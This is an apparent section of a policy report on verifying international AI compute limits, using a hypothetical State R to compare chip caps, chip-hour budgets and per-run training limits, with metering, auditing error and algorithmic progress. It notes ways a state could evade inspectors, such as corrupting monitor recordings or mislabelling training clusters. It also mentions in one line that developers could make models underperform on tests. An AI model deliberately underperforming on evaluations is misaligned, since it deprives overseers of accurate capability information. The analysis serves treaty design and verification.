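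The combination doesn't limit the size of a model, since State R can keep training on 20,000 chips after the bucket is empty. Parties worried about model size still need a per-run limit. The combination also doesn't stop allies from pooling their allowances, so ten states like State R could together run 600,000 chips for 15 days.

### The cost to users with uneven demand

Most customers who rent chips for a short time have ordinary reasons. AWS (2026) lists short training runs, adapting existing models, building prototypes and handling surges in use. According to CFOtech, Google Cloud advises customers to reserve computing ahead of product launches and seasonal peaks, and to prepare automatic responses to surges caused by news or market changes. Giving advance notice is a minor burden for launches and seasonal peaks, but customers cannot give it for sudden surges.

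The combined limit allows State R's busy season of 25,000 chips. It would also allow a research institute to rent 30,000 chips for 20 days while other users kept 12,000 busy, because the total of 42,000 is below the peak limit and a full bucket would last 27 days at that rate.

Brief, very high demand is harder to accommodate. Suppose a popular new service raises State R's use to 80,000 chips for two days. The bucket could easily supply the chip-hours, but the peak limit holds use to 60,000 chips, so a quarter of the computing must be delayed or dropped. The whole surge would have used only 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, spread over millions of separate requests.

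Lasting growth, by contrast, eventually empties the bucket. If one firm's use triples from 10,000 chips to 30,000 while everyone else in State R uses 8,000, the country needs 38,000 chips. A full bucket covers that for 33 days. After that, State R's firms have to cut their use by 18,000 chips, or nearly half. Unless they could rent abroad, the old cap would have held them to 20,000 from the first day, so the bucket gives them about a month to raise prices, turn customers away or make their models use less compute.

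The parties could keep the peak limit from restricting the new service by exempting chips that only answer users' requests, while still counting their use against the bucket. State R would then have an incentive to describe a training cluster as a customer service, and a rental contract that lists only chips and dates cannot show whether that description is true.

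## Metering what was consumed

A count of the chips in a data centre in June is good evidence of how many were there in May, but not of how many hours they ran or who used them. To check a consumption budget, the parties therefore need continuous records that link each hour of use to a customer and each customer to a state.

Computing power is the easiest of AI's ingredients to account for. Baker and colleagues compare it with data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water by how specialised each resource is and how large its physical footprint is. AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, while datasets and algorithms take up almost no room. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing power by examining operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. But these are mostly properties of the hardware,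 which don't depend on how much the chips were used.

### Bills, logs, counters and meters

The parties could draw on five kinds of record:

| Record | What it measures | How to get operations from it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's bill | Chip-hours held | Multiply by 3,600, the peak rate and an assumed utilisation |
| Workload log | Chip-hours per job, the model and the text it processed | Multiply tokens by parameters, then by six for training or two for running |
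| On-chip counter | Operations performed | Subtract repeated operations if the budget excludes them |
| Power meter | Energy | Multiply by operations per joule |
| Network tap | Data passing between chips | Re-run samples to confirm the declared jobs, then add up their operations |

Providers already keep the first record, since the chip-hour is the industry's standard billing unit. If the treaty counts reserved time against the budget, the bill needs no conversion. Erben and colleagues suggest using providers' data to check what AI developers declare, but warn that it gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run. That matters less for a state's total, which includes all of the customer's computing. A bigger weakness is that the provider and the customer may belong to the same company, in which case the bill is only an internal record.

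Charging a budget also requires linking the billed customer to a state. Erben and colleagues describe "know your customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering, which can cover a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners. Even when companies answer honestly, it can be unclear which of them should count as the consumer. Microsoft, for example, hosts products that use OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from them, and since April 2026 it has received none. If the two companies came from different states, the treaty would need a rule for whose budget to charge. The simplest rule is to charge the state of the company that holds the chips.

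Logs contain more detail because they separate one job from another. But when jobs share a chip, engineers cannot measure each job's utilisation separately. Chip-by-chip logs are also unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 chips, where hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are enough for a budget if only one state's customers use the cluster, but if two states share it, inspectors need a separate record for each state.

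A counter built into the chip would come closest to measuring operations directly. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could offer the most transparency of any method, but the other parties would have to trust the chip's supplier, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Power meters can stand outside the chip. To convert their readings, inspectors multiply the power P by the chip's efficiency e at each moment and add up the results:

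operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Suppose State R's chips each draw 600 watts at 40% utilisation. They then perform about 660 billion operations per joule. In a year, 20,000 of them use 105 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which corresponds to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The difficult part is e, which depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the cooling, and the clock speed. A faster clock raises power use more than it raises the number of operations. Baker and colleagues note that the same readings may fit several kinds of work, each with a different number of operations, so inspectors may have to ask the operator to show the results of one of them.

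Measuring chip-hours is much easier because the meter only has to distinguish a working chip from an idle one. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies power to each server and protecting them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre, but inspectors would then have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip avoids the subtraction but may require changes to the servers. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its instruments, so that no data leaves the building without the owner seeing it.

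In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes adding network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, to existing data centres and re-running the declared work on separate computers. Both sides would provide some of these computers and compare the results. According to Cankaya, the evidence could identify each pass of data through a model, and when and on which hardware it ran. Together with the booking records, this would link operations to a renter.

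Much of this equipment is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more hopeful forecast, that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which might include installing purpose-built hardware. A budget measured in chip-hours could start sooner than one measured in operations, using bills, electricity meters and regular inspections.

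### Compute accounting

Each record can be wrong, so inspectors need to compare them. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Inspectors measure how much computing took place and check how much of it the declared jobs explain, which is ideally 100%. The site balance does the same for hours, but inspectors cannot tell from it whether a job that occupied 30,000 chips was the one declared.

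The main obstacle is utilisation, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues offer three ways round it. One is to assume that the operator ran its jobs efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × expected utilisation)

Inspectors can estimate the expected utilisation from what similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, or from a theoretical model of the job and the hardware. They should choose a high figure, since a low one would let an efficient operator account for more hours than its declared jobs took. But a high figure makes honest operators with lower utilisation look guilty. If State R uses its whole budget at 40% utilisation and the inspectors expect 50%, its declared operations account for only four-fifths of its chip-hours, leaving 35 million unexplained.

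Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by basing the figure on what operators can achieve in practice rather than on a large overestimate. They also suggest helping slower operators reach it. This would mean sharing know-how with a rival, but the gains are limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% in training.

Alternatively, inspectors could estimate operations from power readings and limit how many a job may perform for each one it declares. Developers who repeat the forward pass during training perform eight operations for every six they declare. If inspectors make no allowance for repeats, these developers' declarations will account for only 75% of the measured operations. Inspectors could allow eight operations for every six declared, but then the declaration for a job without repeats will seem to account for a third more operations than the job performed.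 Running a model normally involves no such repeats, so this approach suits inference better than training.

The remaining approach is to check that the chips' power use, or another physical signal, matches what the declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of current measurements from outside the chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to permitted work, here idling and inference, and flagged everything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

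These results are impressive, but a treaty would have to apply the method to far more chips. If each of State R's 20,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too few to establish that rate. The method also depends on a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording sets off constant alarms, which at least makes the fault obvious, but Kimpson found that a corrupt one can let hidden training pass unnoticed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording.

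None of the three approaches works if the declarations are false. An operator could, for example, declare the same job twice to explain hours it spent on something else. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors search for duplicate and near-duplicate jobs and require them to be rare. Inspectors would also re-run random samples of the declared work and check that the results match. Sampling and accounting support each other, because an operator whose hours are all accounted for has little computing left for faking results.

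Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes. How to count repeated operations is one such ambiguity, and the parties should settle it before anyone installs a meter.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose are part of a plan that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to establish that the computing they can see went where the company claims, and that the company has no other computing that they cannot see. The procedure starts with the company's own logs.

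1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For inference, it also records the model and the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the different chips' hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate work that makes models more capable from other work, and the company estimates how much of its computing was idle.
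3. It publishes the totals with its conversion ratios, its method, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 5% of the computing in this category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would miss it about 21% of the time, and three independent samples would all miss it about 1% of the time. These figures assume that readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description, which is doubtful when the company writes the description.

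Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to evade it. They estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. They published quickly and admit they are not very confident in any single detail.

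The proposal's charts show how a disclosure might look. In one, a hypothetical company uses 64% of its computing for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle.

Treaty auditors could use the same logs, but they would need the renter's state for every job. They would need to classify jobs by purpose only if the treaty had a separate rule for some of them, such as the cap on research computing that Dean and Larsen propose. Skipping the classification removes one source of error. But a government can put more effort into deceiving auditors than a company can, so 6% is a working figure for State R rather than a prediction.

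### How a 6% error eats into the budget

If State R reports that it used exactly its budget of 175.2 million chip-hours, a 6% error means the true figure could be up to 10.5 million higher or lower. That is as much as 1,200 chips could supply in a year. At 40% utilisation, it is enough for 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the threshold above which the MIRI draft would ban a training run.

State R is certainly within its budget if it reports no more than 165.3 million chip-hours, and certainly over it if it reports more than 186.4 million. A figure in between could be either, so the parties need a rule for handling it. If they act only on a certain breach, State R gains about 11 million chip-hours. If State R has to prove compliance, it loses about 10 million. The second rule is better because State R can recover this loss by installing better meters, but the parties should inspect before treating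 a figure in the uncertain range as a breach.

Errors at different sites may partly cancel out. If State R's computing were spread equally over ten sites whose meters each had an independent error of 6%, the error in the total would be only about 1.9%. But if the 6% error came from a wrong conversion ratio used at all ten sites, the total would also be off by 6%.

A budget in operations adds uncertainty about utilisation. If State R's true utilisation could be anywhere from 36% to 44%, the total could be almost 17% higher than reported, or 29 million chip-hours. Estimates from the hardware and from the models differ too much to resolve a difference that small. Erben and colleagues would regard a mismatch of more than tenfold between them as evidence that a developer had broken the EU's reporting rules. That threshold might catch a crude lie about one model, but it is far too loose for a yearly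 budget. The parties would do better to set the budget in chip-hours and use operations as a cross-check.

Accurate totals are not enough for a per-run limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers checking that training stays below a limit technically harder than checking that chips only run permitted models. The harder check has the advantage of allowing some training to continue.

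### Undeclared chips

Meters cover only the sites that inspectors know about. A hidden data centre with 1,200 chips could add as much computing as the 6% error, and better meters elsewhere would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden sites as a separate problem from undeclared work at known sites.

To find hidden sites, the parties would have to track chips from the factory and look for the buildings that house them. Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers disclose large transactions, and that regulators could also use satellite images and track energy use. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden site needs builders, maintenance staff, and suppliers of chips and electricity, any of whom might report it if the treaty protected and rewarded them. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work, because a government could involve only a small, loyal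 group.

An undeclared site undermines both a cap and a budget, but a breach is harder to prove under a budget. If inspectors found 1,200 extra chips in State R, that would prove a breach of the cap, but under a budget State R could say that the chips had never run. The treaty should therefore make failure to declare chips a breach, whether or not anyone used them.

Hosts outside the treaty leave a similar gap, since they have no duty to meter use or share their records. The parties could close it by allowing their firms to rent large clusters only from hosts that accept the same metering.

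### State R's annual statement

Suppose the parties charge for occupied time. State R's own 20,000 chips were busy for 80% of the year. Its firms also rented the 30,000 chips in the neighbouring state for 1,000 hours and used them for 700 of those hours. No foreign customers used State R's chips.

| Line | Chip-hours (millions) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at home | 175.2 | Inspectors' chip count |
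| Out of service | 9.0 | Repair records and inspections |
| Idle | 26.0 | Power meters |
| Used at home | 140.2 | Workload logs and power meters |
| Used abroad | 21.0 | Host's bills and logs |
| Reserved abroad but unused (no charge) | 9.0 | Rental contract and host's power meters |
| **Total charged** | **161.2** | Home and foreign use added together |
| Annual budget | 175.2 | Treaty |
| Unused budget | 14.0 | Budget minus total charged |

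At 40% utilisation, the total corresponds to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The meters may be off by up to 6%, so the true total lies between 151.5 and 170.9 million chip-hours. State R has stayed within its annual budget even at the upper figure. The neighbouring state's accounts should show the same 21 million chip-hours under State R's name.

If the treaty also includes the 30-day bucket and a peak limit of 60,000 chips, the result is less clear. Suppose State R began the rental with a full bucket and ran the rented chips for 700 hours without a break while keeping 10,000 chips busy at home. Its 40,000 chips were well below the peak limit and used an estimated 28.0 million chip-hours, while the bucket allowed 28.4 million. But the true figure could be as high as 29.7 million, so inspectors cannot tell whether State R broke the limit. To be sure of staying within it, State R would have had to stop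 the rented chips about 57 hours earlier.

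## What each limit does to the training of dangerous models

State R's annual statement comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but inspectors cannot tell from the total whether its firms trained one very large model or thousands of small ones. The difference matters because a model's abilities depend heavily on how many operations were used to train it.

A per-run limit directly restricts the number of operations used to train one model. An annual budget restricts only the year's total, so State R may put all 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations into one model. A cap on installed chips sets no limit on operations, so State R could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations by using its 20,000 chips for four years.

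Training methods improve while a run is under way, which limits how long a run is worthwhile. If they improve threefold a year, the longest worthwhile run on State R's own chips is the 11 months calculated earlier, or 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If they improve sixfold, it is less than seven months, or 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. As long as State R rents no chips abroad, the cap therefore limits its largest worthwhile run to slightly less than the annual budget would allow.

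### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

Limits of this size no longer look strict, because Anthropic has disclosed how little computing it needs to train its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this figure includes training after the first stage. In a year, State R could train two models at 10²⁶ operations each and have a fifth of its budget left, or it could train eight models at 3 × 10²⁵ each.

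In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But a regulator who looked only at models above that threshold would miss several of the year's leading models.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it would cover only the 10–20 most advanced models. They thought the lower figure would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports comments by co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more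 efficiently than they do. That expectation makes the proposal more credible, although the claim of greater efficiency also flatters the company.

The disclosure is also a problem for some of the treaty proposals. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations. That ban would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models, which were at least ten times too small, though the reporting and licensing thresholds of 10²⁵ might have applied to them. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁴, slightly below what the best models of August 2025 required, to leave a margin for better methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

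It also weakens one way of catching false declarations. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training operations from its test results and investigating models that do unusually well for the computing their developers declare. But outsiders generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家. Inspectors who relied on such estimates would have suspected an honest developer of hiding operations.

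### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls. They combine the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F the number of training operations, k the effect of scale and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and get an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by about 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

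At that rate, State R's 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations will achieve as much next year as 1.5 × 10²⁷ do now, and as much the year after that as 9 × 10²⁷ do now. State R's chips and accounts would look the same throughout. By the same formula, lowering a per-run limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations offsets only about 15 months of progress.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues get anything from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which of Meta's model families they use. Their central estimate is ninefold when they follow the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest capability. They also assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little on small runs and much more on large ones.

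A measurement on small training runs gives a lower rate of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This would be mildly reassuring for a treaty, because a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than a large declared one.

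The table shows how many chips, running all year, could match what State R's 20,000 can do today. Scher and Thiergart (2025) use the threefold rate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 10,500 | 5,500 | 2,900 |
| 3-fold (Scher and Thiergart) | 6,700 | 2,200 | 740 |
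| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3,300 | 560 | 93 |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best methods) | 2,200 | 250 | 27 |

Inspectors would struggle to find clusters this small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment. At sixfold progress, one such container could do State R's present yearly work within three years. backslashN has a similar worry about Plan A, a proposed agreement that would let developers publish new methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them.

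### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure the result as pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

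This doesn't mean State R's budget should shrink seven times as fast. Loss falls when a developer uses more operations as well as when its methods improve, so the speed-up is not a rate of algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once using the research and spare computing power accumulated in that time. If so, the fast decline may not last.

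Two broader capability indices also give reason for caution, because they stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. The parties would be rash to rewrite a treaty because of nine months of data from one company, or to assume that the old rate will continue.

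### Ways to index the limit

To keep the same effect, a limit has to fall as methods improve. The simplest way to lower it is on a fixed schedule. If methods improve sixfold a year, a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall to 4.2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 6.9 × 10²⁴ after two. States could plan for these reductions without having to agree on new measurements. But if methods really improved threefold a year, the budget after two years would be too low by a factor of four, and if they improved ninefold, it would be too high by a factor of more than two. A fixed schedule also cannot account for a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

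Erben and colleagues suggest linking the EU's threshold to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of their size. This suits a rule that selects models for scrutiny, but it would work badly in a ban. If every state obeyed, the largest new run would be no bigger than the limit, so each review would cut the limit at least tenfold. If one state cheated with a huge run and the others found out, the limit would rise for everyone.

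Test results are a more direct guide. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their capability scale usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which progress had not sped up. A state could also tell its developers to make their models do badly on the tests, which would delay a cut in the limit.

Another option is to limit loss itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measurements but sees drawbacks in loss as a limit. The main one is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts.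 oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 has the highest score. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the format of the test, and each company measures it on its own code, so losses can't be compared between companies. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic warns that companies held back by a limit on pretraining would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

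The parties could also leave the decision to officials. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year for the EU, and note that there may be reasons to raise a threshold at a review, for example if society has learned to cope with models that were once risky.

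A veto makes cuts hard to agree on, because the state closest to the limit has the strongest reason to block them. The parties should therefore combine a schedule with reviews, so that the limit falls automatically unless they agree to stop it, and officials can lower it faster in an emergency. They should apply the schedule to the per-run limit rather than the whole budget, because a sixfold cut in the budget would leave State R with enough to run only 3,300 chips next year, including those that answer users' questions.

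### What a per-run limit leaves out

A per-run limit is only as good as its definition of a run. Scher and colleagues include any process that adjusts a model's weights, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting, by default, all computing that directly contributes to those adjustments in a released model. Even with definitions this broad, a budget covers computing that a per-run limit can miss:

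| Computing | Per-run limit | State R's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Not counted towards the final model | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted if the definition goes beyond pretraining | Counted |
| Writing synthetic training data | Counted only if the definition includes it | Counted if State R's firms hold the chips |
| Training a model whose outputs another model learns from | Usually counted as a separate run | Counted only if State R trained it |
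| Original training of a downloaded model | Counted only under a cumulative rule | Not counted |

Reinforcement learning is the most important item because developers now use so much of it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it and other later training took about 20% of the computing for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. According to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, reinforcement learning used almost as much computing as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the two stages use equal amounts, a limit that counts only pretraining allows twice as many operations as it appears to.

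Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. Developers also let models do more computing per answer in the same few months, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. One test, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a firm in State R uses a model with one trillion parameters to generate one trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The firm then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on the text, which takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The training run uses less than a fifth of the computation at which the MIRI draft's ban applies, although generating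 the data took twice that amount.

Both steps would count against State R's budget, but together they use less than 1% of it. If the firm bought the text from a foreign AI company instead, and the treaty counted computing against the state of the company that held the chips, only the small run would count against State R's budget. If someone abroad had trained the large model, that training would not count against State R's budget in either case. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the operations in a distilled model's final run don't reflect the computing behind it.

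Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, which State R's 20,000 chips would reach in three and a half hours. Without this limit, State R could download a strong model and add almost 10²⁴ operations of its own.

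### Research compared with final runs

Before a final training run, developers test ideas in many smaller runs, most of which never become products. The more computing these runs use, the less a budget leaves for the final model. If nine-tenths of State R's computing went into experiments, its largest final run would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2.5 × 10²⁶.

The final training run seems to be a small part of a large developer's computing. Anthropic rented an estimated 950 million chip-hours short-term in the third quarter of 2026. If each chip is counted as an H100 at 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would have used 7% of that, and a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing, which also included long-term contracts. The rest had to cover customers, experiments and other models, but the estimate doesn't show how it was divided among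 them.

Better figures are becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a public measure of how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor it. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company under their proposed cap uses 20% of its computing for research that improves capabilities and 51% to serve customers. If State R used the same 20% share for such research, it would have 5 × 10²⁵ operations, still enough for five training runs of 10²⁵ each.

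A budget constrains a state that develops its own methods more than one that copies published methods, because the copying state can skip most of the failed experiments and put more of its budget into the final model. Patel and Han's result suggests that such a state should copy datasets first.

A per-run limit, by contrast, does not restrict small experiments. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, State R could perform 2,500 experiments of 10²³ operations a year in search of better methods, and each success would make the next legal run more powerful. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, including research on ways of selecting and generating data, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. AI systems also do a growing share of this research, and a per-run limit does not count the computing they use for it.

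### Does training compute still predict danger?

One reason to limit training compute is that the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer has to plan the number of training operations in advance, and outsiders can check that number without seeing the company's secrets. It is also related to performance. Erben and colleagues show data on 231 language models in which larger runs clearly achieve lower loss. They argue that companies have generally used efficiency gains to make larger models rather than to save computing.

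The connection is much weaker when the models come from different years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less computing to train it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would have required about 28 times as many operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers loss a much better measure for pacing AI than computing alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of recent progress.

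Training compute predicts a model's danger less well than its general ability. It predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well, but Erben and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for any single task. A government that wanted a model for cyberattacks would care about a few specific skills and could concentrate its later training on those. According to IT之家, McCandlish concludes that computing remains important to AI research, but that regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

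A per-run limit can still work as a ceiling. With a given year's methods, a small enough run cannot produce one of the most capable models, and a ban doesn't need to assume anything more. But the number of operations is a poor guide to which larger models are dangerous, so the MIRI draft uses size as a trigger for closer review. Runs above 10²² operations need inspectors' approval, and the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if its abilities look worrying.

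## What each limit does to the running of models

Limits on training don't restrict the use of a model that already exists. The harm people can do by running it often depends on how many copies work at once and how fast each one works. A training run produces a similar model whether it takes a week or a year. But a thousand agents that search a power company's network for weaknesses for one day are far more dangerous than one agent that does the same work over nearly three years, because the slower search gives the company's engineers time to find and fix most of the weaknesses first.

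An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one continuously running session as one agent.

### How many agents a chip can run

The number of agents follows from the operations the chips perform and the operations each agent needs:

agents = chips × peak rate × utilisation ÷ (2 × parameters × tokens per second)

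Suppose a leading model uses one trillion parameters for every token, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second. Each agent then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, an H100-equivalent could run four agents, but 40% is a figure for training. A chip generating text has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly and spends much of its time waiting for them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* also treats memory as the bottleneck, both when a model processes a request and when it generates the answer. Agents make this worse because they keep long texts in memory. AgentX, a test of agent work (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), allows a million tokens of text per session.

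At 10% utilisation, one H100-equivalent runs about one agent. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) supports this with a rough design figure, in which a handful of racks can hold eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, each handling 64 requests at once. If a handful means five racks of 72 chips, that is 1.4 requests per chip. Chips in such racks are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that is about 0.6 requests per H100-equivalent.

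The same chips can run many more agents on models that need less compute. Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. With the most capable models, those chips would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee with a 40-hour week, so 33 to 167 million agents would supply those hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore allows 11 to 57 times as many agents as the most capable models.

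| | Peak limit of 20,000 chips | Burst on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once, leading model | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Employees working the same hours | 84,000 | 2.1 million |
| Agents at once, cheaper model | 230,000–1.1 million | 5.7–28.5 million |
| Time until the annual budget runs out | 1 year | 14.6 days |
| Agent-hours in that time, leading model | 175.2 million | 175.2 million |

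The choice of unit matters more for running models than for training them. Agents at 10% utilisation perform a quarter of the operations the negotiators assumed when they set State R's budget. A budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore let State R run about 80,000 agents all year, while a budget in chip-hours would limit it to 20,000.

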